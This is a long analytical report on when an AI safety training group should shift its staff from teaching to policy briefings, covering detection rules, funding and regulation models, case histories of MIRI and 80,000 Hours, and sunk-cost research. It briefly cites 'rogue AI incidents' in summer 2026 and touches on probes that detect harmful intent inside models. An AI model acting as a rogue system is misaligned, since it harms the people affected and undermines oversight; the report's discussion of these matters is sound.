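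The method would have given the trainers a useful but slow warning of the speed-up in time horizons. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 and METR publishes one reading a month, with a standard error of half a doubling, which roughly matches its error bars. The gap between the old trend and the new one grows by 0.135 doublings a month, so later readings are much stronger evidence than early ones. With the threshold h set at 4.6, the total would reach it after about seven months. Accepting a false alarm about once a year, instead of about once in eight years, would bring the warning only about a month earlier. Seven months is nearly twice the trainers' lead time for a briefing, and by then the horizon would have doubled almost twice.

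Albert Shiryaev, a Soviet mathematician, had solved a different version of the problem in the 1960s. He assumed that the change has a known chance of happening at each step, that a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, and that each reading of delay after the change adds a penalty of c. The best rule is then to raise the alarm when the probability that the change has happened passes a threshold. This is closer to how the trainers reason, since they already think in probabilities. But unlike Lorden's approach, it requires them to state how likely a change is before they have seen any evidence of it.

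### When to spend money on AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), the most detailed published model of this kind for AI safety, assumes that a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers and governments, and can save the rest and earn a return. Each extra dollar spent in a year buys less than the one before, influence gets more expensive as others compete for it, and both research and influence lose value over time. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so money does little at first, then a lot, then little again.

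They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%, although the actual rate was at most 3%. If AGI was likely around 2030, they recommended spending faster when safety was hard, at about 35% a year compared with 25% when it was easy. If AGI was likely around 2050, they recommended spending more slowly when safety was hard, because a funder with little chance of success in the near term does better to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve.

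The model also includes a fire alarm, from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder can then spend 10% of its money over six months, the discounted probability that AGI goes well is 36% higher. If it can spend 20% over a year, the probability is 56% higher. Cook and Corlouer were surprised that expecting an alarm also raised spending beforehand. The 36% and 56% gains are upper limits on what a real trigger could achieve, because a real trigger can be wrong. In the trainers' calculation, the noisy milestone was worth only 28% as much as certainty.

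Several other features make the results hard to use directly. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It assumes that spending can't delay AGI, which excludes the main purpose of Jurkovic's advocacy plan. A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that in the version for teams, people should make their greatest effort only after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was enough to discredit the model. The result follows from the assumption that the movement grows faster than the probability of AGI declines after its peak, but such a plan would be hard to defend to a board.

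Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by adjusting its spending when its timelines change. He compared a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. A funder that moves from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one gains about 40%, and one that moves the other way gains about 20%. Changing the weight on either forecast by less than ten percentage points brings little or no gain, and moving it from 40% to 60% brings very little.

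This looks like a band of inaction, although Cook's model includes no cost of switching. It arises because spending can change by small amounts, and a rate slightly off the best one is almost as good. A funder therefore has two reasons to ignore small changes in forecasts, the cost of switching and the small benefit of adjusting. The trainers must move five people or none, so they have only the first reason.

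*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which all donors act together and decide how much to spend once a decade for two centuries. These simplifications keep the calculation manageable, but a model with one decision per decade can't help anyone choose between acting in May and in September.

### Regulating a technology while learning about it

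*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a similar problem, in which a government must decide how fast to let a technology spread before it knows how dangerous the technology is. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. After t years without a disaster, the odds that one will ever happen are multiplied by e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which a disaster would strike if one is coming. In the model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption.

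The learning rule is the questionable part for AI. If a real danger would take five years on average to cause a disaster, three years without one would cut a 40% belief in the danger to 27%. But if the danger exists only above a level of capability that no model has reached, those three years provide no evidence about it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. Using it can cause irreversible harm, and waiting delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, and gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. They show that the regulator's best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance at each date and changes as the regulator learns. A developer that goes slower than the limit has probably seen something worrying,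 and since it is keener to go fast than society is, society would want it to slow down too. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a simpler case, with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

The adaptive speed limit is also the only one of these guarantees that a regulator would never later want to abandon. The trainers' "80 hours", by contrast, may look wrong by April. A trigger that moves by a stated formula, such as their lead-time formula, is easier to keep because the board has less reason to overrule it.

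In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan examines what a regulator can promise before it knows how well safety research works. The first promise, based on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, caps each company's monthly risk of catastrophe, for example at 1%. The second sets a deadline for each advance, since a rival could overtake a company that waits too long. In Gan's scenario, without further safety research, the last model of the period would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Meeting the cap would take at least 17 months of research with all the company's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

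Gan's solution is for the company to do safety research first and then develop its models along the path it would have followed anyway. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the services they would have had over five years. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, not from measurement. The finding that a pause late in the period cannot repair an earlier breach of the cap depends less on the figures.

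In the companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) found that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant rule before it knows how safety research works, unless that research also speeds up AI capabilities. In that case, the regulator needs to learn how large the rule's downside really is. Gan also found that safety research that takes computing power from customers should come early, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. These findings support fixing plans in advance, though only for the constant rules Gan tested.

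Bostrom (2026) favours the opposite order in many cases. Considering only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die without better medicine, he argues that developers should often move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. Gan's work suggests that the order is hard to settle because safety research may be more productive later, when the models are better, but by then people have already faced the earlier risks. Bostrom and Gan also measure different things, since Gan reports lost services and risk separately, without converting one into the other.

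### Where these models fail

The trainers have to guess the payoffs in their table, and the decision to switch depends heavily on them. If quick work is worth 3 instead of 6 when timelines are short, the switching point rises from 0.636 to 0.875, and the milestone no longer justifies a move. If long-horizon work is worth 5 instead of 10 when timelines are long, the switching point falls to 0.333, and the trainers should already have moved. Halving a guess moves the switching point by 0.24 and 0.30 in these two cases, while the milestone moved the probability by 0.33. A wrong guess can therefore matter almost as much as the evidence, so the board would do well to debate the payoffs first.

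A funder that can't agree on a probability either could choose the split that makes its worst regret as small as possible. If x is the share of effort it moves to quick work, its regret is 4(1 − x) if timelines are short and 7x if they are long, including the cost of switching. The worst regret is smallest when the two are equal, at x = 4/11, or about 36%. Gan's second paper also compares fixed rules by their worst regret. The method requires the payoffs but no forecast, and it ignores the evidence.

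Evidence about AI is also less plentiful than it seems. Suppose a group puts the probability of short timelines at 0.2 and then sees two milestones, each four times as likely under short timelines. If the milestones are independent, the probability rises to 0.8 and the group switches. If the second repeats the first, it rises only to 0.5 and the group should stay. Forecasters who revised their dates in November were largely reading the same METR assessment, so counting each revision as separate evidence would be a serious mistake. METR's measurements are also correlated, because it tests successive models on largely the same tasks. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe how the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the cumulative-sum rule to correlated data, and the extended rule is still nearly optimal when false alarms are rare. But using it requires knowing how the errors depend on one another,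 and the trainers don't know that.

The group's own actions can change the evidence it sees. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists people's reactions to a policy among the things that make new technologies hard to regulate. If the trainers' briefings helped to slow AI development, the time horizon would stall, and under their plan the trainers would conclude that the alarm had been false and return to teaching. They could then undo the policy that caused the stall. Stopping teaching also affects the evidence, because the trainers would no longer learn how easily their graduates find jobs, which was one of their better signposts.

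Irreversible loss is the hardest problem. In quickest detection, a rule is measured by its average performance over many runs, which suits a factory with thousands of batches, but the trainers will see AI replace researchers only once. Shiryaev's rule also assigns the same loss to every reading of delay. A group that wants to influence a law may lose almost nothing by waiting five months, then lose everything in the week of the vote. It should set a last date for switching as well as a trigger, and on that date decide by whether its current estimate is above or below 0.636, without waiting for another reading.

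The trainers have more control over the cost of moving than over the evidence. If a partner university agreed to lend them a teacher and hold their place in the next academic year, that cost might fall from 1 to 0.25. The band of inaction would shrink to between 0.523 and 0.568, and if they started at 0.4, evidence twice as likely under short timelines as under long ones would be enough to make them switch. They could act on an earlier and weaker reading, and they would lose 6.25 instead of 7 if the alarm were false.

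## How long groups took to change course after capability jumps

The trainers' plan allows one month for the director to act and three months for the first briefing. Groups that changed course without a written rule usually took much longer. Several published when and why they decided to change, so their dates give a rough idea of how much time a rule could save.

### Where the time goes

When AI gains a new ability, somebody has to measure it and publish the result. A safety group then has to believe the result, decide what to do about it, and move staff and money. After that, the new work needs time to have any effect. If these five stages take m, b, c, s and e months, the whole delay is

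L = m + b + c + s + e.

The lead time is the last two stages combined. The trainers' rule reduces b to zero and c to a month, because the ten agree to accept METR's figure before they see it. The rule can't shorten m, which depends on METR, and only preparation can shorten s and e.

The slowest stage differs from case to case. Anthropic's speed-up took thirteen months to measure and publish, but some forecasters then changed their forecast dates within days. The two safety groups with the fullest records took months or years to act on the evidence they cited, though most of it became public almost immediately.

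### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its main work about five times since 2000. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, described this history in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. The founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 it built communities of people interested in existential risk. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, which is theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner would think and choose.

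The next change was a response to shorter timelines. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that they thought AGI more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They cited AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and the money and talent flowing into AI. They wanted research that could produce results sooner and apply to systems resembling present-day machine learning. They also planned to spend more time with people at OpenAI and DeepMind, because new companies would have little time to become important if timelines were short.

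About a year passed between AlphaGo's win and this decision. The institute had published another strategy in August 2016, five months after the match, and the staff reassessed their timelines only after that. Their forecast changed modestly, and they still saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. They said they had already been moving in the direction of both changes of plan.

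The new research was mostly private and engineering-heavy, and the institute grew to pursue it. Its 2017 budget was between $2.1 million and $2.5 million, and in 2020 it spent about $7.7 million. In December 2019 the staff reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". One reason he gave was that the work was moving too slowly given when he expected AGI. Short timelines were thus part of the reason the institute began the research and also part of the reason it dropped it more than three and a half years later. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) still thought the research had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

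Soares and his colleagues stopped before they knew what to do next. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the work, and the leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up their views. Spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. The trainers avoid a gap like this by naming the new work in the same sentence as the trigger.

The search ended in 2023, when the institute made policy and communications its main work. Bourgon said it did so because its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than the staff expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some staff more than expected. Timelines alone don't explain the decision, because in a poll that autumn the institute's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

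One colleague, Lisa, disagreed in a note to the announcement. She thought the institute was still best at research, and she expected that over the next one to three years, persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than regulation. Nearly three years later, no major government has agreed to the halt on frontier AI development that the institute wants, though several have passed weaker rules.

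MIRI took longer to carry out the decision than to make it. In May 2024, MIRI (2024) stated its new objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The agent foundations team left at the end of June, according to MIRI's newsletter. Abram Demski (2024), a member of that team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he lost much of his research time in the first half of that year, first to the discussions that led to the decision and then to grant applications and a job search.

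The institute spent 2024 hiring and training. When a reader complained that its year-end update (MIRI, 2024) gave barely any details of what the staff had done, a member of the communications team replied that much of their energy had gone into "revving up." In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller, and their colleagues released a draft treaty with it. The book came twenty months after the institute announced its strategy and almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members of Congress have told the staff that the book influenced their thinking, according to MIRI (2025), but the staff think it is too early to judge its effect.

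Yudkowsky moved much faster than the institute. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, he published an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It was the magazine's most-read page for a week. He already had a reputation and an argument, and he didn't need to hire anyone. Most of the institute's delay came from building a team that could do such work regularly.

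### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good, had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 but still covered many others, from factory farming to nuclear war. On 20 March 2025, it announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Bowerman, 2025) that it would put its proactive effort into AGI. Niel Bowerman, its chief executive, and his colleagues thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier.

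As evidence they cited a Metaculus question. In March 2022 forecasters expected AGI in about 2056 to 2058, and by March 2025 they expected it in 2030. When a reader objected to the question, Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre proxy for AGI and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

On that evidence the delay was up to three years, and at least two things contributed to it. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to run its parent charity, and an interim chief executive took over at the start of 2023. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) acknowledged that a long period of temporary leadership had made ambitious plans harder. Bowerman took charge in January 2024. The staff then discussed the change for more than a year, according to Chana Messinger, who joined shortly before the announcement.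 She found this reassuring because she had worried that other parts of the community were jumping too quickly into whatever was new.

Some parts of 80,000 Hours moved earlier. In January 2021 it had paused its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of promising candidates. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon and so preferred programmes with quicker results. By mid-2025 it had run 491 searches and knew of 24 people who had got jobs partly because of one. It also decided in mid-2024 to start a video programme, whose head began work in early 2025. The programme's channel launched that July, about a year after the decision but less than four months after the March change of strategy. Its first film, about *AI 2027*, drew nearly two million views in a week.

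After the announcement, the podcast's hosts aimed to make about 80% of main episodes about AI, up from about 12 of 38 in 2024. The staff stopped writing new articles on other subjects and raised the bar for listing jobs outside AI. They still went ahead with a career guide covering many causes, because they had a book deal and the text was nearly ready. The guide was due out in mid-2026, more than a year into a strategy meant for short timelines.

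The change also caused problems for other people. An organizer of an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago wrote that the group would probably stop sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice and need to find another adviser. Others asked why Bowerman had not kept the old service and started a separate one for AI. His colleagues answered that a second organization would take too much time. Messinger conceded that the change would probably bring fewer newcomers into effective altruism, but she thought it was still worth making.

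One reader who largely accepted the decision would have liked more notice, which written triggers can provide. If the trainers publish their 80-hour rule in December 2026, their partner university will know five months ahead that it may lose a cohort. A group that relies on discretion can't give that warning before it decides.

In 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), Bowerman and his colleagues promised to identify signs that their strategy was going wrong, but they set no thresholds. A reader asked when they would choose the signs and whether they would publish them. Until January 2026 the page referred to "AGI by 2030". The staff then changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They kept the strategy. It seems sensible not to change strategy over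 a forecast change this small, because AGI in the early 2030s would still justify most of the new work. By November many forecasters had returned to earlier dates, so a reversal in January would probably have lasted less than a year.

### University groups

Student groups can change faster, because they start new programmes every term and have few employees. In January 2025 organizers of AI safety groups met for three days in Berkeley, and one of them wrote up the discussion as an essay, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*. It advised groups to recruit graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, run selective courses, and prefer small gatherings to large events. It recommended governance, which it described as quicker to learn, for students who couldn't contribute to technical research within three years.

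The essay relied on two forecasters, Cotra and Kokotajlo. Cotra had written that month that AI was progressing almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take experts several hours. Kokotajlo's forecast, adjusted for the end of 2024, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. It put 19% on 2025 and 19% on 2026, years that are now over or nearly over without such AI. A group would have been wrong to close in 2025 because of this forecast. The essay advised groups to train successors anyway, because timelines might be longer than organizers thought and a new student would find it hard to revive a dead group.

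Readers disagreed with parts of the plan. One thought undergraduates often looked more promising than graduate students over two years, since newcomers had produced some of the field's best work. Another regretted founding a college club because spending that time on research would have had more impact. The essay likewise advised organizers who do useful research not to give it up for more organizing.

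This is one organizer's advice, and it doesn't show how many groups followed it. The Chicago group reportedly planned to find new career advisers, but it was responding to a decision by 80,000 Hours. A capability jump can therefore affect a student group through another organization's decision, in which case the total delay includes both the organization's and the student group's.

### Money

A group that changes its work may have to find new donors. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $4.38 million, about 57% of what the institute spent that year. At the end of 2024 MIRI's staff didn't know how many of their earlier funders would also pay for communications and policy work. They could afford to switch to that work because they had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

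A year later, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised just over $1.8 million, plus $1.6 million in matching funds, which together made up 57% of its $6 million target. MIRI then reported further large gifts in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Donors' full response to the new strategy therefore came about two years after MIRI announced it, and a group without reserves might have closed in the meantime.

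Grants can also limit what a group may do. The student organizers' essay warned that groups funded by Open Philanthropy could not do political work or lobbying. If the trainers' grant had such a term, their five staff could brief legislators on the facts but might not be allowed to back a bill. They should read their grant agreements before writing the rule, because negotiating new terms could easily take longer than the month they allow for the decision.

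It is harder to tell whether spending on AI safety as a whole kept pace with AI. No funder could raise its budget tenfold a year to match the time horizon, so a fairer test is whether funders spent as fast as their own beliefs implied they should. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model suggested that they spent too slowly, but it rests on many guesses and predates ChatGPT. Among individual groups, 80,000 Hours increased its spending from $3.15 million in 2020 to $10.38 million in 2024, whereas MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, slightly less than in 2020. An increase in one group's budget doesn't show that money moved quickly to the work that short timelines made most urgent.

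Campaign donors moved faster. In August 2025 investors and an OpenAI co-founder launched Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to AI regulation, with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October 2026 that the committee had received no new donations in the previous quarter and had spent $28.4 million. By then, committees that favour AI safety had become major donors. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million of spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given another $3 million to a committee supporting the California legislator Scott Wiener.

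Those three sums total $8.2 million, which is only part of what the safety committees spent. Leading the Future spent the same amount opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. Hashim and Irwin's account is not entirely detached either, since their outlet's reporting may have helped turn OpenAI's staff against Leading the Future.

The safety committees had a strong reason to hurry because the midterm elections were in November. Some of their donors were OpenAI and Anthropic employees with money to give. The committees also had an opponent, Leading the Future, though Hashim and Irwin think the summer's rogue AI incidents hurt it. The committees' growth is therefore weak evidence that existing funders changed their minds about timelines, since much of the money may have come from people who had not funded safety work before.

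### Inferring causes from dates

| Group and change | Evidence cited | Date of decision | Interval before the decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, new research directions | AlphaGo's win in March 2016; money and talent entering AI | First half of 2017 | About a year | Largely failed by December 2020 |
| MIRI, end of that research | Disappointing results, reported in December 2019 | December 2020 | A year | Two years looking for a new plan |
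| MIRI, policy and communications | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public's response | 2023, announced in January 2024 | At most 13 months after ChatGPT | Book and draft treaty after a further 20 months |
| 80,000 Hours, headhunting | AI more likely to come soon; more relevant jobs | 2023 | Unclear | 24 placements by mid-2025 |
| 80,000 Hours, focus on AGI | Forecasts that had moved earlier since 2022 | March 2025 | Up to three years | New video channel within four months |
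| University groups, published advice | Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts | Early 2025 | Weeks after Cotra's revision | No count of groups that followed it |
| Safety political committees | A rival committee in August 2025; incidents from July 2026 | By October 2026 | 14 months or three | Elections within three weeks |

How long each group took depends on which event you count from. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, but MIRI's staff did not mention it when they explained their change of course that December. MIRI's move to policy took about three years counting from GPT-3, but less than ten months counting from GPT-4. The student organizers responded to Cotra's revision within weeks, but according to their essay, Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for years.

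Companies also release notable models so often that almost any decision follows one closely. If a notable model appears every three months, a decision announced on a random date will come an average of six weeks after the latest release. A short interval is therefore poor evidence that the release caused the decision.

Both organizations also had new leaders. Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023 and announced the new strategy three months later. Bowerman took over at 80,000 Hours fourteen months before his announcement. New leaders often review strategy regardless of what is happening in AI, so the capability jump may have been the reason for each change while the new leader explains its timing. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The public's reaction may also have mattered more than the models themselves, as MIRI's own account partly suggests.

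The sample is also biased toward groups that changed course, because they publish explanations, while groups that looked at the same evidence and kept their strategy usually don't. A group that considered switching for six months and decided against it would be just as informative, but it has no date to put in the table.

A board could easily keep better records by writing down its members' timeline probabilities each quarter and what they would do if those probabilities rose. If MIRI had done this since 2016, its staff could say how much of each change in strategy came from timelines and how much from failed research. The trainers' written rule will produce this kind of evidence whether or not they follow it, because it specifies in advance the event from which to measure their response time.

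The time between a decision and its first result is easier to measure reliably, because it doesn't depend on knowing why the group decided. MIRI took twenty months from announcing its strategy to publishing its book, and the video programme took about a year. Neither figure includes the time spent measuring the capability jump, accepting the evidence and deciding what to do.

### When slow work has to start

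At the current pace the time horizon grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so slower groups have to start when it is much shorter. Under the trainers' formula, with its limit of 160 hours, work with a total delay of L months must start when the horizon reaches

160 × 2^(−L/d) hours,

where d is again the doubling time in months.

| Total delay | Starting point if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Starting point if it doubles every 7 months |
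|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as the trainers plan | 74 hours | 108 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months, like the video programme | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 17 months, with fourteen spent deciding | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| 20 months, like MIRI's book | 3.4 hours | 22 hours |

Public models had passed a time horizon of 16 hours by November 2026, when METR put the longest at up to 27 hours. At the current pace, they will reach 160 hours in late August 2027. A twelve-month project that begins now would finish in December 2027, more than three months too late, when the horizon would be about 300 hours. If the pace fell back to a doubling every seven months, models would reach 160 hours in May 2028, five months after the project finished.

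The row for seventeen months shows how much time a rule could save the trainers. If they took as long to decide as Bowerman's team did after he became chief executive, and then needed three months for a briefing, they would have had to start discussing the change around the end of 2025, when public models reached a six-hour horizon. With a rule that limits the decision to a month, they can wait until about the end of April 2027. The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because 80,000 Hours was changing the work of more than thirty people and the trainers are moving five. The trainers also need time to agree on the rule, but they can do that while they are still teaching.

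A long delay also makes a wrong forecast of the pace more harmful. If a group sets its starting point using a doubling time of d₁ and the true figure turns out to be d₂, its work will be ready

L × (1 − d₂/d₁)

months late, or early if the result is negative. With d₁ at seven months and d₂ at 3.6, a group with a four-month delay is two months late, while one with a seventeen-month delay is more than eight months late. The slow group loses four times as much from the same mistake. It therefore has more reason to plan for the fastest plausible pace, even though that makes a false alarm more likely.

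A group that has missed its starting point can still shorten the delay. Anything it begins in December 2026 has a little under nine months before the 160-hour mark. An institute with no staff or contacts is unlikely to be ready in that time. A group that hires somebody legislators already trust might be, because it would need much less time to build a reputation. 80,000 Hours similarly hired for video before it changed its strategy. The trainers could do the same by starting their one-day-a-week pilot now. If the rule is triggered in May, the person running the pilot will already know which legislators respond to calls.

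## Why safety groups resist changing course

80,000 Hours discussed its change of strategy for more than a year, while the trainers' rule gives their director thirty days. A long delay can come partly from good judgment, because staff know things about their programme that a time horizon doesn't measure, and partly from reluctance to admit that earlier work no longer matters. A board that can't tell the two apart may end useful work or keep paying for work that is no longer useful.

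### Unfinished work and money already spent

The skills, trust and unfinished work that make up most of a group's switching cost are good reasons to stay put, because they affect what it can still achieve. The years and money spent building them are a sunk cost. The group can't recover that time and money whether it stays or switches, so the amount spent shouldn't affect the choice.

If training is again worth twice as much as policy work when it finishes in time, and nothing when it doesn't, an eighteen-month cohort is worth 36 months of policy work. If r months of work remain and p is the probability that AI arrives too early, the trainers should finish the cohort as long as

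p < 1 − r/36.

Before a cohort starts, r is 18 and the limit is 1/2. With six months to go, the limit is 5/6, and p is probably lower because less time remains. A group should therefore be much more willing to cancel a planned cohort than one that is nearly done.

The formula doesn't include the twelve months already spent. If the partner university pulled out at that point and the trainers had to start again, r would return to 18 and the limit to 1/2, even though they would have spent the same twelve months. The board could ask itself whether it would continue the programme if someone had handed it over that morning, for free and in its present state.

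### What the experiments found

In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing a company's research money between two divisions. Half chose which division got the first $10 million, and half were told that someone else had chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing choice to justify having made it, a pattern he called escalating commitment.

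Later attempts to repeat the study have mostly had weak results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), 365 participants showed no sign of escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one other attempt, from 2022, with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

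The evidence that money already spent influences people's decisions is stronger, though also uneven. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) had a ticket seller charge the first 60 season-ticket buyers at the Ohio University Theater a randomly chosen price of $15, $13 or $8, then excluded six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

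Setting prices at random is a good design, because keen theatregoers might otherwise pay more. But each group had fewer than twenty people, and the differences were significant only because Arkes and Blumer used a one-sided test. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent. Ketel, Linde and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects*, with random discounts on extra tutorials. In the full sample, students who had paid more neither attended more sessions nor performed better.

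Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline company. In one version, the company had spent millions on a plane that radar can't detect, the project was 90% complete, and a rival had just started selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would pay for the last 10%. In another version, the company had spent nothing, and students were asked whether to start such a plane with its last million dollars. Only 10 of 60 said yes, and the result was the same when the sum was $10 million.

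None of these versions separates money spent from progress made. The 48 could finish the plane for one more million, whereas the others could not. Conlon and Garland, among others, later varied the two separately and found that closeness to completion had a robust effect and money spent had none. Some of what looks like a fallacy may therefore be a rough form of the reasoning in the trainers' formula, although finishing a plane that nobody will buy is still a mistake.

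Across 100 samples from studies published between 1976 and 2013, the average sunk-cost effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). With an effect of that size, the average person who has spent a lot is more inclined to persist than about 69% of people who have spent little. The effect was 0.58 for using something already paid for and 0.44 for continuing a project, a difference that could be due to chance. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference. In decisions about continuing a project, the effect was larger if a long time had passed since the first decision.

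Participants in most of these samples answered hypothetical questions, and only three samples consisted of non-students used to making economic decisions. The effect may also not extend to effort, which is most of what the trainers have put in. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to find the effect for mental work, though these experiments tested only whether people use something they have worked for, not whether they continue a project.

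For a group that makes its own estimates, a more important result is that money already spent can inflate them. Students who had already spent the money on the radar-proof plane rated its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for students who had not. If the trainers overrate their teaching by the same fifth, the probability of short timelines at which they should switch will appear to be about 0.70 instead of 0.636. They would still switch at the 80-hour milestone, which raises their probability to 0.727, but not if they overrated their teaching by 29% or more. Someone who has never taught on the programme should therefore check the payoffs before the board adopts them.

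### Why organizations tend to stay the same

A group can resist change even if nobody in it reasons badly. Michael Hannan and John Freeman's *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) argues that customers, funders and regulators prefer organizations that deliver the same quality every time and can explain how they spent their money. Doing this takes stable roles and routines, which are also hard to change, so the organizations that survive tend to be rigid.

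Reorganizing adds a risk of its own. New organizations fail more often than old ones because their staff are still learning their jobs and outsiders don't yet trust them. An organization that changes its mission or main methods loses some of its old reliability before it builds any new reliability, so for a time it is as likely to fail as a new one. A longer reorganization prolongs this danger. Small organizations are more likely to attempt such a change and more likely to fail during it.

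Hannan and Freeman defined an organization's inertia relative to how fast its surroundings change. A group that takes a year to change course would be quick in flood protection but very slow in AI.

Studies of organizations suggest that change can help but is risky at first. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993), in *Resetting the Clock*, studied Finnish newspapers over almost two centuries and found that a change in a newspaper's character raised its immediate risk of closing, though the added risk declined over time. Haveman (1992), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, studied Californian savings and loan associations during deregulation and found that change could improve both profits and survival when conditions had shifted dramatically and the new business built on existing skills. Neither study could assign change at random, and failing newspapers have more reason to try something new,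 so the changes may not have caused all of the added risk.

The trainers' plan meets these standards fairly well. Conditions in AI have shifted, the five staff already know some legislators, and the other five keep a routine that funders recognise. A plan to turn all ten into a public campaign group would use much less of what they can already do.

### A research team that dropped its main method

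In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models stopped giving priority to its leading method. The method used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity in terms that people might be able to read. If x is the list of numbers inside the model at some moment, a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, such that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

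where only a few of the strengths f are above zero at any one time. Researchers hoped that each pattern would correspond to a concept, such as deception or a request for a weapon.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. They compared the method with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. The probe took little compute and worked better. Because of this result and similar work elsewhere, the team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

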